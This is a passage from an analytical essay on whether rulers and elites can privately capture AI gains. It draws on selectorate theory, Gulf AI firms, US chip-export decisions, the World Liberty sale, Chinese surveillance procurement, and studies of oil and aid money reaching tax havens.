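Some rulers have shared resource wealth that they didn't need people to produce. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage monopolised the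 oil wealth. (How much oil money rulers divert is a separate question, on which there are direct measurements.)

So a government that lives on rents doesn't necessarily neglect its people. But Eibl and Hertog attribute the sharing in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. The sultan shared to keep power, rather than to invest in people who would later pay taxes.

Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would persist under advanced AI. A government could detect nearly every plot and put down an uprising with autonomous drones, and a ruler who had bought off the population could later return to repression. Olson gives reasons to expect little from revolts even without AI. In a country of a million people, someone who helps to overthrow a tyrant receives about a millionth of the benefit but bears the full burden of taking part. Resolute autocrats have survived while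 inflicting terrible suffering. Oman suggests that rulers may still take the threat of revolt seriously, presumably because they would lose everything if one succeeded.

Votes are a stronger protection, since citizens don't need a job to vote. A democratic leader who depends on millions of voters still has to offer them something after AI has replaced their labour. Drago and Laine accept this and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their favourite example is Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already quite democratic did not. Drago and Laine therefore think that few countries could copy Norway quickly.

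Olson argues that democracy tends to emerge when several groups are strong enough to stop any one of them from taking over, and none can withdraw to rule a territory of its own. Widely available AI models might help preserve this balance, although control over data centres and robots would probably matter more.

But democracy might work less well than McGuire and Olson's model suggests. They proved that a majority with a large enough share of the country's market income would redistribute nothing to itself and would provide the ideal level of public goods. That result depends on the majority having market income to lose. If wages were a tiny part of the economy and a few people owned the computers, most voters would gain from growth only through taxes. They would want to tax as heavily as an autocrat would, though they would divide the money among many more people. Voters who owned some of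 the computers, directly or through a public wealth fund, would have a reason to tax less, because heavy taxes would reduce their own market income.

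## Which AI gains people in power hold today

Saudi Arabia owns Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models, through a public wealth fund called the Public Investment Fund, but Saudi citizens have no vote on who runs the fund. *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025) carried the fund's announcement that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman would chair the company. He was already prime minister and chairman of the fund's board, so he leads the government, the fund and the company.

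The small-coalition and personal-command views both assume that people in his position can keep valuable AI gains from others. If most of the gains end up with customers, shareholders or taxpayers anyway, rulers have much less to lose by agreeing to share.

### Control of companies

Humain hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025). In November 2025, it announced a deal with Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and another to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI. It also has a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Whoever controls such a company can influence which suppliers get contracts, who gets the senior jobs and which customers get computing power. The crown prince can shut other people out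 of these decisions because he holds the posts responsible for them.

But a chairman doesn't own the profits, which on paper belong to the fund, and so to the Saudi state. If Humain earned $1 billion, the government could spend it on clinics, which would come to less than $30 for each of roughly 35 million residents. To give a hundred supporters $10 million each instead, someone would have to divert the money, perhaps by awarding overpriced contracts to the supporters' firms. Nothing in the fund's announcement suggests that anyone has done this. The legal barrier looks weak, though, because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament to demand the accounts.

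Controlling an AI company can also benefit a ruler even if the company loses money. Humain's language model, ALAM, works especially well in Arabic, and Kahn reports that its designers also meant it to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. A ruler could value a popular model that avoids those topics.

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the ruler's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* describes him as chairman of the country's sovereign wealth fund and of G42, its leading AI company. He also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and the state investor Mubadala founded, according to Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala, G42 launch technology investment company MGX*. At an MGX board meeting in September 2025, he endorsed investments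 in OpenAI and in a deal for 51% of the chip company Altera, as The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025) reported.

Selectorate theory would predict this. Any ruler would want to keep a national security adviser loyal, and this one holds several of the most valuable posts in the country's AI industry. But the president might also have made these appointments simply because he trusts his brother or thinks him good at the job. The appointments alone aren't enough to tell whether they are rewards or sensible delegation, and they may well be both.

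Outsiders have some influence over G42. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* identifies Microsoft as a minority shareholder and lists its president, Brad Smith, among the directors. Smith can ask to see the accounts and object to a deal that would cost Microsoft money. Microsoft is publicly traded, so a retired teacher whose pension fund holds its shares has a tiny indirect claim on G42's profits, though no control over the company. Tahnoon has control as chairman, but that post doesn't reveal what share of the profits, if any, belongs to him.

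### The World Liberty sale

A much-disputed American case concerns private income rather than control. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Of a first payment of $250 million, $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities. At least another $31 million was to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East. In *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, Weiss (2026) reports that World Liberty confirmed the sale and that the two men who signed for the buyer also held senior posts at G42.

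Trump's later financial disclosure, for 2025, shows that two of his companies received nearly $263 million from the sale after costs, according to *Inside Trump’s $1.4 billion crypto empire* (Grigera Naón, 2026). This may be consistent with the $187 million figure, which covers only the first payment.

It's less clear how much of this belongs to Trump himself. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that one of the two companies, DT Marks Defi, holds 38.25% of World Liberty's parent, and that Trump's relatives hold 30% of DT Marks Defi. If Trump holds the rest of DT Marks Defi, his indirect interest in World Liberty is about 27% and his relatives' is about 11%. PolitiFact also cautions that some of the cryptocurrency income in the disclosure may have gone to overheads or co-investors.

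The White House replies that there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters he didn't know about the sale and said, "My sons are handling that." These answers are about control, but someone can stop managing a company and still receive money from it. Conversely, the Saudi crown prince can manage a company without owning its profits.

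The sale attracted attention mainly because the UAE later obtained American AI chips. The Biden administration had held up exports to G42, partly because officials worried about its connections to Chinese companies. In May 2025, the Trump administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE, and in November it authorised the sale of 35,000 advanced chips to G42. Five Democratic senators describe this sequence in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They value the chips at over $1 billion and point to $1.4 billion of arms sales to the UAE that the administration approved in May 2025.

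The senators' letter also raises a second transaction, in which MGX used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The issuer normally holds the customers' dollars in safe assets and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, the issuer would earn $80 million a year on $2 billion of tokens for as long as nobody cashed them in.

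World Liberty says any claim that the sale was connected to the chips is "100% false". Its spokesman, David Wachsman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any role in the sale. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said that Trump takes no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties and that Witkoff follows government ethics rules. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them. The two sides were still arguing about the timing in late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

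The order of events does not prove an exchange. A foreign investor might buy into a president's family business in the hope of goodwill, without anyone promising anything. The United States also had other reasons to approve the chips. The UAE had announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the country, and the Biden administration had itself helped to broker a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment in G42 in 2024 that was supposed to clear the way for chip exports. Saudi Arabia received a similar approval in the same week of November 2025, which the sale of a stake to Emirati investors can't easily explain. (The Trump family's company has licensed its name to developments in Saudi Arabia as well, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

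The approval is therefore more suspicious the less likely it was without an exchange. If officials had an 80% chance of approving the chips without an exchange, their approval raises the odds that there was one by a factor of only 1.25, even assuming that an exchange would have made approval certain. If that chance was only 20%, the factor is 5. The underlying disagreement between the administration's critics and defenders is about this baseline probability, and a more detailed timeline won't settle it.

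The sale produced a large private gain from cryptocurrency, whether or not anyone offered anything in return. That gain counts among the spoils of AI only if the buyers bought, or paid more, because they wanted AI chips. Showing this would require the same evidence as establishing an exchange, and that evidence is missing.

### Permission to import chips

Governments can withhold chips much more easily than downloadable AI models, because they can stop chip shipments at the border. They can also use export licences to choose which buyers within a country get chips.

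The clearest example is a US rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026. It allows three groups to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence: the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies or contractors; G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries.

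Any other company in the UAE that wants the same treatment has to apply. The US commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The decision rests on a "case-by-case assessment" of American security and foreign policy interests, which includes the applicant's compliance record. These criteria are reasonable, but they leave much to the judgement of the three officials.

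Under the rule, officials also intend to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that this isn't an authorisation, so MGX's suppliers still need approval for each transaction. G42 and Core42 already have permission, but it expires on 6 April 2027 unless officials extend it or the two firms "become US companies" first. The rule doesn't define that phrase, so whoever interprets it will have a valuable permission to grant.

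The 35,000 chips for G42 cost roughly $30,000 each. Suppose G42 could earn an extra $10,000 from each chip over its lifetime because few companies in the region can import such chips. Permission to import them would then be worth $350 million. This rent would disappear if anyone could import the same chips, so an approved company has a reason to want the list of approved companies to stay short.

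The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) officially justifies the rule by citing the two countries' military partnership, the UAE's support in the war with Iran, and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings influenced it, though a published rule would be unlikely to contain such evidence.

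Export controls give US officials something to offer a particular chip buyer when they decide applications one at a time. If the United States banned all chip exports, or allowed all of them, officials would have no such power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change loosened the controls and gave officials more discretion.

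Enforcement involves similar choices, and a company can gain as much from a halted investigation as from a new licence. In a November letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the administration to preserve its records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips and was reportedly under investigation for diverting some to China. The letter cites reports that the Commerce Department's inquiry moved to the Justice Department and changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. Even if accurate, these reports don't explain why the inquiry changed.

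A benefit shared by a whole industry is a poorer reward for an ally. CREW's *Trump’s administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*, an investigation by a Washington watchdog group, describes DAMAC, a Dubai property developer that paid Trump's companies $12.5 million in 2025 and plans to build data centres in the United States. Trump signed an order to ease permits for data centres. The order may well help DAMAC, but it also helps every competitor that wants to build them, so it's much weaker evidence of favouritism than an approval for a single company.

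World Liberty has applied for a national bank charter, and a federal regulator has given preliminary approval. Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors hold 49% of the planned bank's holding company, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The president's family and a foreign official would therefore both profit if the president's own government gave final approval, though this doesn't show that anyone traded favours.

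### Permission to release models

In June 2026, the US government began exercising similar power over AI models. An executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

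If the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the best open ones, a 19-day delay uses up about a sixth of the developer's lead. It also gives customers a reason to try a competitor. A company that could lose this much at short notice has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who decide on such delays, even if none of them asks for a favour.

A government needs this power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and it may have to act quickly. Whether the power becomes a private reward depends on the limits around it. Officials who have to publish their criteria, give reasons and defend their decisions in court can't easily favour a friend or punish a critic unnoticed. These limits looked weak in November 2026, when The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

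An executive can gain influence by controlling which companies have permission to sell a product, without giving anyone money. Leaders who depend on tens of millions of voters can do this too, since a president can still decide which few companies may sell their best product in a given month. This fits the finding, in revised versions of selectorate theory, that leaders with large coalitions don't necessarily rely on public goods.

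### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on the security services comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI by combining almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. When unrest broke out in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the following quarter.

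It's harder to tell whether the purchases worked. The authorities buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless, or even harmful. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which the police can't control. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI had less unrest than places that had bought little. Heavy buyers may have differed in other ways, for example by having more police officers. The researchers tried to allow for such differences, but they couldn't observe the technology preventing any particular protest.

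The suppliers benefited as well. Companies that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49% more software in the two years after it than before. They wrote more for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to companies that didn't win contracts. Access to government data is a likely reason for the extra output. Software trained on police video can also recognise a customer in a shop, and three of the same researchers had earlier found that access to government data helped Chinese AI firms write commercial software.

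In this case, the police decide who can use the system and whom it watches, so almost everyone else is shut out. The protection it gives the regime is closer to a club good, because every senior official is safer if there are fewer protests. The profits go to the suppliers' owners, and some of the commercial products reach ordinary customers.

In this case, spending on repression seems to have helped a young industry grow, which complicates the broad-growth view. People often see repression and innovation as alternatives, since frightened people may be less creative and investors dislike unpredictable governments. But a ruler could want both, and might not have to give up much growth to get more control.

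But a ruler can buy facial-recognition AI without AI dominance. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. It found no similar pattern in imports of American AI. These are correlations, and a government that fears unrest may buy many things at once. Still, they suggest that this gain has already spread well beyond the leading countries. Dominance might add independence from foreign suppliers.

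Both studies cover a period before AI systems could hold a conversation or summarise thousands of private messages. Newer systems could make surveillance considerably cheaper because the police would need fewer people to read and listen. That would bring the security services closer to the hypothetical automated forces that the personal-command view depends on, but we can't tell how close from evidence about cameras.

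### Shareholders and the supply chain

Many of the companies that profit most from AI are not under a ruler's control. Anyone with enough money can buy shares in Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, and each share of the same class carries the same right to dividends. A president's cousin receives no more per share than a dentist does. The main barrier is price, and it keeps out a lot of people. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. These rents are private goods, but millions of people hold them, and a ruler can't easily take a share away from one and give it to another. (A government that took a stake of its own in an AI company would be in a different position.)

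Rents are usually easier to keep where buyers have no alternative. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

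Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

| Stage of AI production | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
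| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |

By this measure, making AI models is the least concentrated stage in the table, though public debate tends to focus on the companies that do it. The most concentrated stages are further up the supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan does close to nine-tenths of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip.

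The index for models may understate how concentrated the profits are, because it measures use. On OpenRouter, closed models took nearly all the revenue. The index also can't include models that governments or companies keep secret. Akimitsu acknowledges that concentration isn't the same as market power. A company can have a large market share because it is better than its rivals, and lose that share as soon as it raises prices.

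Control over the far end of the supply chain may be worth more as a threat than as a source of income. If an AI chip sells for $30,000 and contains $1 worth of the metal gallium, tripling the price of gallium would add only $2 to the cost of making the chip. The producer would earn little. But if chipmakers couldn't do without gallium and the producer stopped selling it, they couldn't make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that the danger from such bottlenecks is the loss of supply rather than a higher price.

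China produces almost all the world's gallium, so its government can decide which foreign buyers get any. The Dutch government similarly decides where ASML may export its best machines, although the company's profits go to shareholders around the world. In both cases, officials can control access without owning the profits.

These positions may not last. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with published reserves, refining is more concentrated than the reserves are. Other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay for them. Copying ASML would probably be much harder. A ruler who wanted to profit from a bottleneck for decades would therefore do better with ASML's machines than with gallium, but one person's relatives are unlikely to control either.

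### Records that would settle the dispute

People in power already hold company posts, permissions and surveillance systems that they can deny to others. There is much less public evidence that they personally own the profits from AI, partly because the relevant records are private.

In the World Liberty case, the most useful record would show who owns Aryam Investment 1, the company that bought the 49% stake, and where its money came from. If Sheikh Tahnoon used his own money, he made a private investment. If a state fund or G42 paid for this stake in an American president's family business, there would be much more reason to ask what the UAE expected in return.

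Trump's next annual disclosure is due on 15 May 2027, but it will show his income, not the terms of any agreement. A lawsuit might reveal more. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, is suing Trump and World Liberty over the Emirati money. World Liberty says it follows all US laws. If the case goes ahead, a court could order the company to hand over documents that journalists have not seen.

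To test for favoritism in export permissions, researchers would need every application, including the refusals. They could then compare companies that have business ties to officials with similar companies that don't. If the connected companies won approval more often, or weeks sooner, than others with equally good compliance records, that would be far stronger evidence of favoritism than the order of events in one case. If they did no better, the official explanations would look more convincing.

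For Humain and G42, it is easier in principle to find out whether profits stay with the state or go to suppliers who overcharge, because the answer depends on prices. Procurement records could show whether either company pays more than the market rate for buildings, electricity or consultants, and who owns the firms it pays. Beraja and colleagues could study facial recognition in such detail only because China's finance ministry kept a database of government contracts. An equally detailed database for Gulf AI companies would show where their profits go.

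G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free access to chips on 6 April 2027 unless American officials extend it or treat them as US companies. If officials extend it, they could publish the compliance record that justified the decision and apply the same standard to a company that Sheikh Tahnoon doesn't chair.

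## What oil, aid and civil conflict show about private capture

The small-coalition view assumes that people who can keep a prize within a small group will take risks for it that a larger group would refuse. AI is too new to test this properly, but ethnic groups have fought over oil for decades, and rulers have had plenty of oil money and foreign aid to share or hide.

### Fighting for the whole prize

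Mayoral and Ray (2022), in *Groups in conflict*, model a group that can either accept an equal division of a prize with the rest of the country or fight for all of it. Each side's leader asks every member for the same effort and picks the level that is best for the average member. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Suppose a group that makes up a tenth of the population is competing with everyone else for a private prize, such as the income from an oil field. If the group wins, each member gets ten times as much as an equal division would provide. The other side would divide the prize among nine times as many people, so its members have less reason to exert themselves. If doubling a person's effort always quadruples the burden on them, each member of the small group exerts three times as much effort as each opponent. The small group then supplies a quarter of the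 total effort and has a 25% chance of winning.

If an equal share is worth 1, a 25% chance of getting 10 is worth 2.5. Subtracting about 0.94 for the effort of fighting leaves 1.56, which is more than the equal share, so the group prefers to fight despite a 75% chance of losing.

In general, with quadratic costs, a group with a share m of the population wins a private prize with probability

p = √m / (√m + √(1 − m)),

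and prefers to fight if p(1 + p)/2 is greater than m. This is true of every group smaller than a quarter of the population and of no larger group.

Large groups have more reason to fight when the prize is public. Suppose two sides disagree about how to divide a television budget between religious and secular programmes. One viewer's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's, so members of both sides have the same amount to gain from winning the whole budget instead of half. They therefore make the same effort, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the population, m. If the cost of effort is quadratic, fighting is worth m + m² times as much as an equal division, so the group prefers to fight only if it makes up more than about 62% of the population. Other cost functions would move this threshold, but never above about 71%.

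In the table, a value above 1 means that fighting is better than an equal division.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of winning a private prize | Value of fighting for a private prize | Chance of winning a public prize | Value of fighting for a public prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4.98 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 25% | 1.56 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 37% | 1.00 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 62% | 56% | 0.71 | 62% | 1.00 |
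| 80% | 67% | 0.69 | 80% | 1.44 |

The public prize here benefits everyone in the group but not outsiders. Religious programmes are no use to secular viewers, so they are closer to a club good than to clean air. The result supports the earlier suspicion that club goods could give even a leader with a large coalition a reason to compete for dominance.

Because fighting wastes effort, there is always a peaceful division that both sides would prefer to a fight. The group with a tenth of the population would settle for about 16% of the private prize. But if a country consisted of ten such groups, each ready to fight all the others, together they would want about 156% of it. Buying off one small elite is therefore much easier than buying off every group that could rebel, and Mayoral and Ray point out that when there are many potential rebels, no peaceful division may satisfy them all.

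The model gives each person the same fighting strength, so it fits villagers with rifles better than generals who command drones. Mayoral and Ray acknowledge that it can't apply to very small groups, because they couldn't threaten anyone. A ruling coalition of 100 people is dangerous because of what its members command, which the model leaves out.

### Oil, rights and group size in 145 countries

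Mayoral and Ray tested these predictions on data from 1960 to 2006 for 1,475 ethnic groups in 145 countries, counting a group separately in each country where it lives. They treated a group as in conflict in any year when it fought the state and more than 25 people died in battle.

Group size alone explained almost nothing. Larger groups fought slightly more often, but the p-value was 0.555, meaning that if size made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong more than half of the time.

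Group size did seem to matter once they considered what each group might be fighting for. They measured the private prize by the area of the oil fields in a group's traditional homeland and the world price of oil. The more oil a group had, the stronger the tendency for smaller groups to fight (p = 0.016). They measured the public prize by how few political and civil rights people in the country had, reasoning that there is more to gain from taking over or overthrowing an autocratic state. The fewer rights people had, the stronger the tendency for larger groups to fight (p = 0.014, for 1975 to 2006). These two patterns work in opposite directions, which may be why size had seemed not to matter.

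Mayoral and Ray could not think of another explanation that predicts both patterns. Small groups may need oil money to buy weapons, which would help them catch up with larger groups, but wouldn't explain why, among the groups with the most oil, the smaller ones were more likely to be fighting. Small groups may also find it easier to organise, as Olson argued in earlier work, but this doesn't explain why large groups fight more where people have few rights.

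The effects are modest. Among groups with a great deal of oil in countries with full rights, being 23 percentage points larger made a group about 4% less likely to be in conflict in a given year. Among groups with no oil in countries with the fewest rights, the same difference in size made a group 5.5% more likely to be in conflict. Groups were in conflict in only about 4% of years, so both changes are around 0.2 percentage points. The effects would be larger over time, because the estimates hold the previous year's conflict constant and conflicts tend to last.

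Mayoral and Ray found similar results when they replaced oil with minerals or land, and when they replaced the rights index with measures of autocracy or exclusion from power. The results were less certain when they excluded East and Central Africa, which accounts for 15% of the observations but 30% of the conflicts.

*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2011), an earlier study comparing 138 countries, found a similar pattern using two measures of ethnic division. Fractionalisation is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, so it is highest in countries with many small groups. Polarisation is highest in countries with two large groups. Fractionalisation was more strongly associated with conflict where the likely prize was more private, and polarisation where it was more public. The study shares two of its three researchers and its main proxies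 with the later one, so the two aren't fully independent.

These findings should be applied to rulers with care, because most of these groups were outside the government and the data don't show who started each conflict. A small group with oil may be defending its land from a state that wants the revenue, whereas selectorate theory is mainly about the people who run the state. "Small" also means something quite different here, since the average group contained a tenth of its country's population, or two million people in a country of 20 million.

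The measure of the public prize is also questionable, because control of an autocratic state brings jobs and contracts that a ruler can give to supporters. Selectorate theory would count these as private goods. Mayoral and Ray acknowledge this problem for government jobs but think the jobs are mostly public from the group's point of view. The oil result is easier to interpret, since one group can clearly keep oil income from another.

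### Oil money in tax havens

Conflict data show which groups fought, but not who kept the money. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues looked for that money in deposits in 17 tax havens between 1977 and 2010, using restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The data show how much residents of Nigeria, for example, held in Swiss banks each quarter, but not which residents held it.

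Rulers can often decide how much oil to produce, but most can't control the world price. The researchers therefore studied what happened to deposits when the price changed, and compared oil-rich countries with countries that had similar governments but little oil.

When the oil price doubled, deposits held in havens by residents of oil-rich autocracies rose by about 22%. These deposits averaged about 7% of GDP, so the increase was worth about 1.5% of GDP. Doubling the price also raised GDP by about 10%, so about 15% of the windfall seems to have gone into haven accounts. There was no such effect in oil-rich countries that were not autocracies.

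The 15% estimate applies to the extra income from a price rise, and the share of ordinary oil income that goes offshore could differ. A preliminary version of the research, summarised in FREE Policy Briefs' *Empirical Evidence on Natural Resources and Corruption*, put the share at "at least 8 percent" in countries with poor political institutions. The figure depends on the data and method, but both estimates are substantial. On a windfall of $10 billion, 15% is $1.5 billion, or $15 million for each of 100 people.

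The data don't name the owners, so other people could have moved the money. Foreign oil companies are an obvious possibility, but a profit that a British company shifted from Nigeria to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands would count as a Cayman deposit, not a Nigerian one. Ordinary tax evasion is hard to rule out everywhere, but it can't explain much in Gulf states that have no income tax. Deposits in London and Paris also didn't rise as much as deposits in Switzerland, as they should have if residents had moved their money abroad only because there was little to invest in at home.

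The timing also suggests that political elites owned much of the money. In oil-rich autocracies, haven deposits rose by about 4% in each of the three quarters before an election held on schedule. In oil-rich countries generally, they rose by about 8% in each of the three quarters before a successful coup, though this estimate rests on only eleven coups. People who might soon lose power have good reason to move their wealth where a new government can't reach it.

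Deposits are a very incomplete measure of private capture. They leave out villas, yachts, shares, cash that stays in the country and accounts in the name of a shell company. If someone in Nigeria owns a company in Panama that has a Swiss account, the deposit counts as Panamanian. About a fifth of haven deposits belonged on paper to residents of other havens, and Andersen and colleagues found signs that oil money had reached these accounts too.

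The other 85% of the windfall may therefore include large private gains as well as public ones. In the earlier example, a ruler with 100 supporters could keep 70% of the budget. The oil data can't confirm or rule out a share that high, because they miss money the ruler keeps in the country and public money spent on favours, such as an overpriced contract for a cousin who banks at home.

### Aid money in tax havens

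Foreign aid is more like a guaranteed national share than oil is, because the money comes from outside and the provider usually has some idea of what it should pay for. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) applied a similar method to World Bank payments. Their main sample was the 22 countries most dependent on these payments, each of which received aid worth more than 2% of its GDP a year.

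In a quarter when a country received World Bank aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in tax havens rose by about 3.4%. These deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the increase was worth about 0.075% of GDP, or 7.5% of the aid. Deposits in other foreign financial centres didn't rise.

Wars and financial crises, which might bring in aid and drive out private money at the same time, don't seem to explain the result. Deposits showed no unusual trend before the payments arrived, and leaving out countries during wars, natural disasters and financial crises didn't change the main result. The researchers also found the effect when they used only the part of the payments predicted by the Bank's earlier commitments, which a sudden crisis couldn't have influenced.

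The effect was smaller where local firms did more of the work, the opposite of what one would expect if local contractors were sending their earnings abroad. It was larger in more corrupt countries and on projects that the World Bank later judged unsatisfactory, as one would expect if officials were taking the money. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that officials were responsible.

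The money in the accounts needn't be the aid itself, because aid is often fungible. If a donor pays for a road that the government would have built anyway, someone could move the money saved into a Swiss account, and the donor would still have complete receipts for the road.

The estimate varies a lot with the choice of countries. When the researchers included all 46 countries that received aid worth more than 1% of GDP, the rate fell to about 4%, and they could not rule out zero. Among the seven that received more than 3%, it was about 15%. A large inflow may tempt officials more or weaken the institutions that restrain them, but the countries that receive the most aid were often poorly governed to begin with. With only seven countries in the top group, the data can't separate these explanations.

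Andersen and colleagues suggest that aid leaks less than oil income because donors monitor it. That is plausible, but the seven most aid-dependent countries lost about as much as the oil-rich autocracies did, so monitoring may not be enough where an inflow is very large compared with the economy. A share of the world's AI income could easily be that large for a poor country.

Deposits again give a lower bound on private capture. Leaked records from firms that set up shell companies show that people in the receiving countries created more of these companies when aid arrived, but not how much money the companies held. The relationship between aid and deposits looked similar after governments began to exchange more tax information in 2009, although the estimates for shorter periods are imprecise.

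### Whether coalition size explains what rulers provide

Selectorate theory holds that rulers provide private or public goods according to how many supporters they need. This is more specific than saying that someone may steal oil money simply because nobody can stop them. *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book in which the theory's founders published their main statistical tests, reported that larger winning coalitions were associated with better results on nearly everything from economic growth to literacy.

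Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in the book's tests. The book measured coalition size (W) using components of standard democracy ratings, so its measure was closely correlated with democracy (about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). Its tests therefore needed to show that W mattered even among equally democratic countries.

Suppose that coalition size (W) and democracy usually rise together, and that literacy is higher where both are high. A normal regression separates their effects by relying on countries where the two differ. The book instead replaced each country's democracy score with the part that the size of the coalition and selectorate could not predict. This attributed to W any association with literacy that it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if the researchers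 had left democracy out of the regression.

National income caused the same problem. In the test on savings, the original estimate for W was 12.64. Richer countries tended to save more and to have larger coalitions, and the estimate wrongly included 23.04 points of the effect of income. It also wrongly included an effect of democracy, which lowered it by 7.82 points. Correcting both errors leaves an estimate of −2.58, which isn't statistically significant.

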